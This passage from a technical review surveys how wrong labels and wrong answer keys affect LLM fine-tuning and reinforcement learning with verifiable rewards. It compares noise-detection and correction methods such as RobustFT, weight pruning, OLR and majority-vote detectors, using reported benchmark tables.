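The comparison has no model trained on clean labels, so it is unclear how much of the lost accuracy RobustFT recovered. At 70% noise on FPB, RobustFT's accuracy is 76.2% in one table and 73.2% in another. The original model scored 75.5%, so it is also unclear whether RobustFT raised or lowered accuracy relative to that model.

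Removing the checker lowered MMLU accuracy at 30% noise from 68.2% to 65.3%, the same as the model scored without fine-tuning, while removing the reviewer lowered it by only 0.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing which replies to trust. Luo and colleagues designed RobustFT for open-ended text, but all five tests have short answers, and four have a fixed set of options, so the results give little evidence of how well it works on essays, summaries or advice.

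Independent comparisons with RobustFT are hard to find. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) cite it in *REALM* but do not use it as a baseline. Their method estimates each annotator's reliability, and they argue that methods like RobustFT address a different setting because those methods ignore who supplied each label.

### Wrong answers compared with typing and grammar errors

Errors in the request tend to do less harm than errors in the reply. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compares three kinds of noise across three models and three tasks. For label noise, the researchers flipped sentiment labels or replaced answers and translations with unrelated ones. The other two kinds were typing errors in about 10% of the input words and grammar errors in about 15%. The table shows scores on clean tests when 40% of the training examples contained noise.

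| Task and model | Clean data | Wrong answers | Typing errors | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2 0.5B | 94.4 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment, Llama 2 7B | 94.1 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2 0.5B | 68.0 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama 2 7B | 85.7 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
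| Translation, Qwen2 0.5B | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama 2 7B | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Wrong answers did the most damage in every row, while typing and grammar errors made little difference in most rows. Similarly, *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) reports that changes such as shuffling the words in instructions sometimes improved benchmark results.

When 40% of the training translations were wrong, the larger models lost only about two points on the translation test. Like random flips, the wrong translations were unrelated to the input, so the correct translation probably remained the most likely output.

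The exact figures are unreliable, however. Llama 2 scored 79.0 on questions with 20% wrong answers, 52.2 with 30% and 73.9 with 40%. When the researchers repeated its sentiment training at 40% noise with three other random seeds, accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%, so someone who saw only one run could conclude that the noise was harmless or disastrous. The main GPT-2 result, 75.5%, may also overstate the effect of random errors. An appendix gives that figure for flipping labels chosen for their influence on training, and 82.3% for flipping labels at random.

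### Lower scores without lost knowledge

The mathematics results for Llama 3.1 8B suggested that a model can score low even when it has the relevant knowledge. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 scored 1.1% on the sentiment test, which required its output to match the label. Guessing between the two labels would have scored about 50%, so the model must usually have written something other than either label.

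Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted but Not Broken*, show that a model can also learn to give wrong answers while keeping much of the ability to give right ones. They trained a model on 100,000 examples, mostly questions about images, after GPT-4o had replaced 60% of the replies with plausible but wrong ones. It averaged 39.1 over 11 benchmark scores, compared with 61.7 after training on clean data.

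The researchers then looked for the weights behind the wrong answers. They scored each weight $w$ by

$$I(w)=\text{average of }\left|\,w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}\right|,$$

which estimates how much the loss would change if they set the weight to zero. They calculated this on 1,000 corrupted examples, then on 1,000 clean examples with a model trained on clean data. They set a weight to zero if it was among the most important for the corrupted examples but not for the clean ones.

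| Model | Weights set to zero | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on corrupted data | None | 39.1 |
| Same model | 0.84% | 51.4 |
| Same model | 1.16% | 55.2 |
| Same model | 1.39% | 57.1 |
| Trained on 40,000 clean examples | None | 59.3 |
| Trained on 100,000 clean examples | None | 61.7 |

Setting 1.39% of the weights to zero, without adding training examples, recovered 18 of the 22.6 points lost, so the model must have kept much of what it needed to answer correctly. The model trained on only the 40,000 clean examples lost 2.4 points, so most of the damage came from the wrong replies rather than from having fewer correct ones.

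Other experiments support this interpretation. When Gou and colleagues corrupted every group of training tasks except one, the model's performance on that group stayed close to that of a model trained on clean data. Models trained on corrupted data could also tell correct replies from wrong ones. The researchers asked each model whether each training reply was correct and ranked the replies by its answers. With half the replies wrong, they could select a quarter of the correct ones with a precision above 90%, compared with less than 70% when ranking by perplexity. Some training on wrong replies made the larger models better judges. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, gained little from this approach.

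The experiment does not show that all damage from wrong data is superficial. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to make every altered reply wrong, so the model may have learned a general habit of answering incorrectly. False facts scattered through a dataset might not share a small set of weights. The repair also used a model trained on clean data, which a developer would not normally have. In addition, the researchers increased the number of disabled weights until performance improved significantly.

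In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, training on wrong answers mainly changed the later layers, which hold more task-specific information. These layers also changed for inputs on which the model's predictions stayed the same, so large internal changes do not prove that knowledge is lost.

### How the tasks change a method's rank

Gou and colleagues also compared ten methods on data with 50% wrong replies. The table shows their average scores for each type of question, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column also includes two conversation tests. GCE is a loss function that limits the influence of unlikely answers. EL2N, perplexity and self-validation each select examples for a second round of training. EL2N favours replies whose tokens the model predicts accurately, and self-validation prompts the model to classify each reply as correct or incorrect.

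| Training | Short answers (6 scores) | Multiple choice (3 scores) | All 11 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 61.3 | 69.8 | 61.7 |
| Corrupted data, plain training | 43.1 | 67.0 | 49.1 |
| GCE | 44.9 | 68.5 | 51.0 |
| Co-teaching | 42.0 | 62.9 | 48.0 |
| EL2N | 54.0 | 36.1 | 47.1 |
| Perplexity | 52.4 | 67.0 | 54.7 |
| Self-validation | 59.0 | 69.1 | 60.2 |

EL2N ranks second of the ten methods on short answers and last on multiple choice. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in an image, it scored 84.0, close to the 84.3 from training on clean data. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test, it scored 13.0, while plain training on the corrupted data scored 63.8. The examples EL2N selected may have included too few multiple-choice questions. GCE beats perplexity on multiple choice but trails it by more than seven points on short answers.

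The choice of test tasks also affects how harmful the wrong responses look. Plain training lost 18 points on short answers but less than three on multiple choice, so multiple-choice tests alone would have made the wrong responses seem almost harmless.

Data cleaned by a language model can give similarly mixed results. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FiNE*, used language models to filter and improve instruction data, then trained Yi-1.5-9B on it. Their model scored 0.35 points below the official chat version on AlignBench but 8.45 points above it on HalluQA. The two benchmarks use different scales, so the sizes of these differences can't be compared directly.

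### What a fair test needs

A fair test suite should include tasks with corrupted training examples, where damage is most likely to appear. It should also include unaffected tasks, because a method can improve the noisy task while removing examples that other tasks need. Inputs that differ from the training data are useful too. *Understanding and Mitigating the Label Noise in Pre-training on Downstream Tasks* reports that slight noise in the pretraining of image models sometimes improved performance on test data similar to the training data but always reduced it on data from a different distribution.

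A model trained on clean data serves as a ceiling, showing how much accuracy the errors removed and how much of it a method recovered. Ghiasvand and colleagues include such a model and a control dataset whose annotators are about equally reliable. Their method should not help on the control dataset, so a large gain there would suggest that it works for some other reason.

The suite also needs the random-removal control from the standard experiment. If the data covers several tasks, a second control should randomly remove as many examples from each task as the detector did. This accounts for the possibility that a detector that mostly rejects long replies could change a score just by changing the mix of tasks.

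The table shows which of these elements the main training experiments have.

| Study | Tasks with corrupted data | Unaffected tasks | Clean-data ceiling | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber-Genzel and colleagues | Not in the main score | Yes | Yes | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Gou and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but removes the corrupted examples exactly |

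The corrupted GSM8K experiment described earlier includes a clean-data ceiling but reports results only on GSM8K, so it could not show harm to other abilities.

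## Wrong answers in reinforcement learning on mathematics and database queries

The methods described so far train a model to reproduce answers that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own solutions, and a program called a verifier compares each final answer with an answer key. A solution whose final answer matches the key gets a reward of 1, and any other gets 0. Training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. A wrong entry in the key is a form of label noise, and it affects training only by changing which of the model's own solutions earn a reward.

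### One problem with a wrong key

The standard algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of $K$ solutions to each problem and compares them with one another. A solution with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}.$$

Training raises the probability of solutions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

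Take the pens problem again, where twelve pens cost $8. Suppose the model writes eight solutions: five end in $8, two in $6 and one in $10. The advantages depend on the key:

| Answer key | Five solutions ending in $8 | Two ending in $6 | One ending in $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 (right) | 0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| $6 (wrong) | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| $17 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the answer key is $6, training pushes the model towards its own mistake and away from the five right solutions. If the key is $17, the model learns nothing from the eight solutions, and the computation used on them is wasted.

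If a share $p$ of the $K$ solutions matches the key, each matching solution has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, and these advantages sum to $K\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The sum is largest at $p=0.5$, so a wrong key reinforces its answer most strongly when the model already gives that answer about half the time.

### The claim that wrong answers work almost as well

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. To obtain wrong answer keys, they took the model's most common answer to each training problem and kept only the problems where that answer was wrong. The table shows the gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from a starting accuracy of 49.4%.

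| What earns a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (half of all solutions) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Training on wrong answers thus gave more than four-fifths of the gain from training on right ones. But Llama and OLMo models gained little from such rewards or got worse. Training on right answers also worked clearly better on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American school competition. Those problems are newer than the models' training data.

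Even before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and part of the gain came from doing so more often. Its accuracy was 60.9% on solutions with code and 28.0% on those without, and training raised the share with code from 65% to over 90%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, using code every time would have added 11.5 points, less than half of the gain from training on wrong answers.

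In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Clipping can favour behaviour that is already common, and they warn that such gains may not reflect better reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains to contamination, meaning that the training data included test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved.

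### Checking that the wrong answers are wrong

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, raise a more basic objection. They drew 20 of the supposedly wrong answers at random and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers and the original key listed only one. In other cases, the verifier had failed to recognise the right answer in a different form. They then checked the whole dataset:

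1. GPT-5 Pro, a model from OpenAI, listed all the right answers to each problem.
2. A program compared the supposedly wrong answer with this list.
3. GPT-5 looked for matches that the program had missed, such as a decimal in place of a fraction.
4. The researchers read 100 of the results, added any mistakes they found to GPT-5's instructions, and repeated the check on a new sample.

The last sample of 100 contained no mistakes, so the error rate is probably below 3%. Zhu and Kang excluded 16.4% of the data and kept 12,769 problems. A mistake by GPT-5 Pro in the first step does little harm, because a wrong answer that matches its list only makes the dataset smaller.

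The first sample was probably unlucky. If 16.4% of the answers marked wrong were actually right, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more right answers only about 1% of the time.

The same problem can distort a test of a detector. If 16.4% of the labels that experimenters record as wrong are right, a perfect detector would appear to have a recall of 83.6%, and a dataset with a nominal noise rate of 50% would have a true rate of 42%.

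### Training on the verified errors

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong answers, with 16 solutions per problem. Its accuracy was lower than after training on right answers, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, an easier competition. It did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in the required box.

The right answers hidden in the original data probably explain only part of the disagreement with Shao and colleagues, who found a gap of 5 points on MATH-500. When Zhu and Kang varied the noise rate, the average loss grew from 1.5 points at 10% noise to 9.8 points at 100%. If the loss grows at a steady rate, going from 84% to 100% wrong answers adds about 1.5 points, not 4. Training length also matters, because the model trained on wrong answers did best after about 200 of the 600 steps and then declined. Stopping early would have reduced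 the loss.

The wrong answers were easy for the model to learn because they had been its most common answers. Its average reward was 149% higher with the wrong answer keys than with the right ones. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which the model gets rewards for what it already does and stops exploring alternatives. Its solutions were also shorter with the wrong keys, averaging 932 tokens on AIME compared with 1,343 with the right ones.

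The damage is clearer when the model has several attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is right. The model trained on wrong answers did slightly better than the untrained model at $k=1$, but it was up to 6.1 points worse with more attempts because it could solve fewer of the problems at all. Training on right answers gave higher pass@k than any alternative.

### Why five improved algorithms did not help

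Some algorithms aim to correct for a verifier that makes random mistakes. Let $r$ be the reward a solution deserves and $\tilde r$ the one it gets. If the verifier accepts wrong solutions with probability $\rho_+$ and rejects right ones with probability $\rho_-$, the expected reward is

$$E[\tilde r\mid r]=\rho_+ +(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,r.$$

Subtracting the group's average removes the constant $\rho_+$. The remaining signal keeps its direction as long as $\rho_++\rho_-$ is below 1. If both rates are 20%, this signal is 60% as strong as it would be without mistakes, so learning is slower but still moves towards right answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals.

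Zhu and Kang object that most real verifiers follow fixed rules, so a wrong key produces the same mistake every time. They tested five alternatives to basic GRPO with 50% wrong answers:

- **PGFC** corrects the updates using the noise rate, which Zhu and Kang supplied.
- **Dr. GRPO** and **TIS** correct other biases in the updates.
- **DAPO** skips groups in which all solutions have the same reward, and loosens the clipping limit.
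- **SAPO** adapts the clipping to each group.

None of the methods improved on GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct answers. They also did not raise pass@k.

The pens example suggests why. Skipping groups in which every answer gets the same reward avoids wasting computation on the key $17, but it keeps the group with the key $6, because the rewards there differ. Knowing that half of all keys are wrong does not identify the $6 key as one of them.

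### Errors in database queries

Real answer keys contain human errors. As in classification, these may follow patterns that random changes lack. Zhu and Kang tested such errors on BIRD, a Text2SQL dataset, where the task is to translate questions into SQL database queries. The verifier runs the model's query and the reference query and compares the results. If the question is how many customers placed an order but the reference query counts orders, the verifier rewards a model that makes the same mistake.

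Zhu and Kang took 600 random training examples from BIRD and corrected 372 of them, or 62%. One researcher proposed corrections, a second checked them, and another settled disagreements. Zhu and Kang then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. They tested the models on a version of BIRD's test questions in which a company called Arcwise had corrected 161 of 498.

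Models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on corrected examples. Each accuracy has a standard error of about two points because the test had only about 500 questions. The smallest gap is therefore uncertain, but all five models did worse with the original data. PGFC did not help consistently, and models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected examples.

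These losses are moderate for a noise rate of 62%. Some wrong queries may still return the right rows, and others may return results that the model's own queries never match.

### Wrong answers the model can and cannot produce

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, base their account of label noise in RLVR on this last possibility. They call a wrong answer key active if the model can produce a solution that matches it, like $6 in the pens example, in which case training reinforces the error. A wrong key that the model cannot match, like $17, is inactive and wastes samples.

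A key is formally inactive only if the model gives it a probability of exactly zero, but language models give almost every answer some probability, so in practice the distinction is a matter of degree. An answer with probability $p$ appears at least once among $K$ solutions with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. With eight solutions, that probability is 8% if $p$ is 0.01 and 57% if $p$ is 0.1.

Yang and colleagues observed that accuracy on problems with wrong keys at first rises almost as fast as on problems with right ones, because skills learned from the second group carry over to the first. Let $\gamma$ measure this carry-over, $\rho$ the share of wrong keys, and $G_c$ and $G_n$ the average size of the advantages under right and wrong keys. On a problem with a wrong key, the right answer gains on the wrong one if

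$$\gamma(1-\rho)G_c-\rho G_n>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \rho<\frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c+G_n}.$$

If $G_c=G_n$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the limit is a noise rate of one third. Above it, the wrong answers outweigh the correct ones. For inactive keys, $G_n$ is zero, so the limit is 100% and wrong keys only reduce the number of useful problems.

The proof assumes that the right answer starts out more likely than the wrong one. Shao and colleagues' data violate this assumption by design, because each wrong answer key was the model's most common answer.

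### Replacing the key with a rising majority

The early improvement on problems with wrong keys is the basis of Yang and colleagues' method, online label refinement (OLR). It replaces a key with the model's own majority answer under two conditions:

1. In each epoch, the model writes eight solutions to every problem. OLR records the most common answer and its share of the eight.
2. After the first few epochs, OLR fits a straight line to these shares. The line must rise by more than 0.05 per epoch.
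3. The current majority answer must also be the one that has been the majority most often so far.
4. If both conditions hold, the majority answer serves as the key. Otherwise the original key stays.

Suppose the key for the pens problem is wrongly $6, and $8 is the majority answer for five epochs in a row, reached by 3, 3, 4, 5 and 6 of the eight solutions. The line fitted to the share of solutions ending in $8 rises by 0.10 per epoch, so OLR changes the key to $8. The share can rise like this only if what the model learns from other problems outweighs the push towards $6. If all eight solutions had ended in $8 from the start, the line would be flat and OLR would keep the wrong key, but the key would do no harm because no solution would match it.

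Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 800 problems. For inactive noise, they replaced answer keys with text the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they replaced answer keys during training with wrong answers the model had just given. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, where the model scored 24.8% before this training.

| Noise rate | Inactive: GRPO | Inactive: with OLR | Active: GRPO | Active: with OLR |
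|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

At a noise rate of 90%, the model still ended well above its starting accuracy with inactive keys, but fell below it with active ones. OLR helped in every row, but the size of the gain is doubtful because, with active noise, OLR scored higher at 50% than at 30%, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs.

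The 41.9% result also depends on particular settings. Yang and colleagues tried five other values for the required rise, from 0 to 0.2, and three other lengths for the early phase. These eight runs scored between 35.4% and 37.4%, an average gain over GRPO of about 1.2 points, compared with 6.4 for the 41.9% result. With inactive noise at 50%, the other settings gained an average of 3.3 points, compared with 8.8 for the original settings. On a larger Qwen model and on a Llama model trained to reason, OLR added between 0.3 and 1.2 points at the same noise rate.

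The replacement keys provide more direct evidence. At 50% active noise, over 90% of the majority answers that OLR selected were right, compared with less than 70% of those it did not select. Without either condition, the accuracy of the selected answers fell by about 20 percentage points. OLR's two conditions therefore seem to identify majority answers that can be trusted, even if OLR adds only a little to benchmark scores.

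They offer less protection when the majority is wrong. If most solutions end in $6 and the key is also $6, replacing the key with the majority answer leaves it wrong. If the key is the right answer, $8, training pushes $6 down, so its share should fall and OLR should keep the key. Training on an inactive key such as $17 does not push $6 down, and if a wrong majority answer becomes more common for some other reason, OLR could replace the key with it.

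### How tolerance varies by model and subject

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that the same noise rate can harm one model but not another. They trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, using problems that the model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts. To corrupt a problem's label, they sampled 96 solutions and replaced the correct answer with the most common wrong one.

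When up to 30% of the answer keys were wrong, test results in most settings stayed close to those from training on correct keys. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong keys. On graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, Qwen did worse once at least half the keys were wrong, as did Llama in mathematics and science. Llama's reward during mathematics training was almost the same whatever the share of wrong keys, so it learned the wrong keys nearly as easily as the right ones.

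Rahman and colleagues link this to how quickly a model stops improving on its training problems. When trained on eight mathematics problems, all with correct answer keys, Llama 3.2 3B came within 1% of its highest reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. They also used another language model to judge whether the reasoning in each solution supported its final answer. In mathematics, Llama's reasoning supported its answers much less often than Qwen's, which suggests that Llama was partly memorising answers.

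One experiment tested whether prior training explains tolerance to wrong answer keys. Llama 3.2 3B was trained on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned on worked solutions with full reasoning. This model improved during reinforcement learning even when 70% of the keys were wrong, whereas the standard instruction-tuned version did not. Fine-tuning on worked solutions without the extra text was not enough at this noise rate. Tolerance to wrong keys therefore depends on what a model has already learned, and its model family is only a rough guide to that.

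### How far the studies agree

The experiments use quite different wrong answers:

| Study | Wrong key | Can the model produce it? | Further check that it is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | The model's most common answer | Yes, often | No |
| Zhu and Kang, main test | The same answers, rechecked | Yes, often | Yes |
| Zhu and Kang, random keys | A random whole number from 1 to 1,000 | Rarely | No |
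| Zhu and Kang, BIRD | Human errors | Sometimes, probably | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues, active | A wrong answer the model has just given | Yes, always | No |
| Yang and colleagues, inactive | Text the model is unlikely to write | Almost never | Not needed |
| Rahman and colleagues | The most frequent wrong answer in 96 solutions | Yes | No |

In all three 2026 papers, wrong answers that the model can produce do harm, and do more harm as they become more common. Zhu and Kang measured losses even at 10% noise, while Rahman and colleagues found little effect up to 30% in most settings. These findings differ partly because they rest on different comparisons. A model that keeps its gains at 70% noise may still be several points below one trained on right answers. Yang and colleagues' results by noise rate don't resolve this difference, because they include no model trained without noise.

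Some models could also look more tolerant of wrong answers than they are if some of the answers labelled wrong were actually right. Rahman and colleagues, like Shao and colleagues, relied on the verifier to decide which answers were wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 solutions that verifiers had rejected, which found that 38.5% were right. Choosing the most frequent rejected answer may make the problem worse, since a right answer in an unexpected format is likely to be frequent. Requiring at least one accepted solution per problem removes only some of these cases.

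The effect of the random numbers is harder to explain. They should mostly be inactive, yet training on them left Zhu and Kang's model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained version. Rare matches may cause the drop. If one solution in 16 matches the key by accident, its advantage is 3.9, more than twice that of each $6 solution in the pens example. Yang and colleagues used text that would hardly ever match. Unlike Zhu and Kang, they also penalised the model for moving far from its starting point.

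*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that studies of noisy rewards cover different kinds and levels of corruption. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random mistakes mostly slow learning, while wrong answers that follow the model's own errors lower its final accuracy.

### Detectors that trust a low loss

Small-loss selection is unreliable under GRPO because a low loss is not evidence that the label is correct. When all eight solutions to a problem have the same reward, their advantages are zero and so is the loss. This happens when the key is right and the problem is very easy or very hard, but also when the key is wrong and no solution matches it. Small-loss selection would therefore accept the key $17 as clean.

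Yang and colleagues tested small-loss selection at a noise rate of 50%. With active noise, the model trained on the selected problems scored 18.1%, below the untrained model (24.8%), random selection (34.8%) and training on everything (35.5%). With inactive noise it scored 36.6%, slightly above training on everything (36.1%) but below random selection (38.0%). The model could learn little from the problems this method kept.

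Treating answer keys as correct when the model often matches them would avoid the $17 error. But Zhu and Kang's model matched wrong keys about two and a half times as often as right ones, so this detector would favour the wrong ones. For Llama in mathematics, the reward would be weak evidence of the noise rate.

### Detectors that trust the majority answer

Another simple detector flags a key if it differs from the model's majority answer. Its verdict on the pens problem depends on both the key and the majority:

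| Answer key | Majority says $8 | Majority says $6 |
|---|---|---|
| $8 (right) | Keeps it | Flags it by mistake |
| $6 (wrong, active) | Flags it | Misses it |
| $17 (wrong, inactive) | Flags it and suggests $8 | Flags it but suggests $6 |

This detector, which flags keys that differ from the majority answer, would catch almost none of Shao and colleagues' wrong keys at the start of training, because every one was the majority answer. It would catch nearly all inactive keys, but would also flag every right key where the majority is wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems. Flagging by majority could therefore remove many of the hard problems a model has most to learn from, much as small-loss selection removed correct examples of rare classes.

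Rewarding the majority answer instead of using an answer key can work for a while. In Yang and colleagues' tests, one such method, TTRL, scored 36.9%, slightly more than GRPO with half the keys wrong. But Rahman and colleagues found that in longer training only mathematics-specialised Qwen models benefited from a majority reward. After 846 steps on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B gave the final answer 0 to unrelated questions. In one solution, it correctly worked out that a recipe needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave 0 as its final answer. All the solutions agreed, so each earned the full reward. A detector that checked keys against this model's majority answer would have flagged every correct key as wrong, except those that were 0.

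Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which researchers obtained trusted labels for 20% of the problems. This prevented such a collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random.
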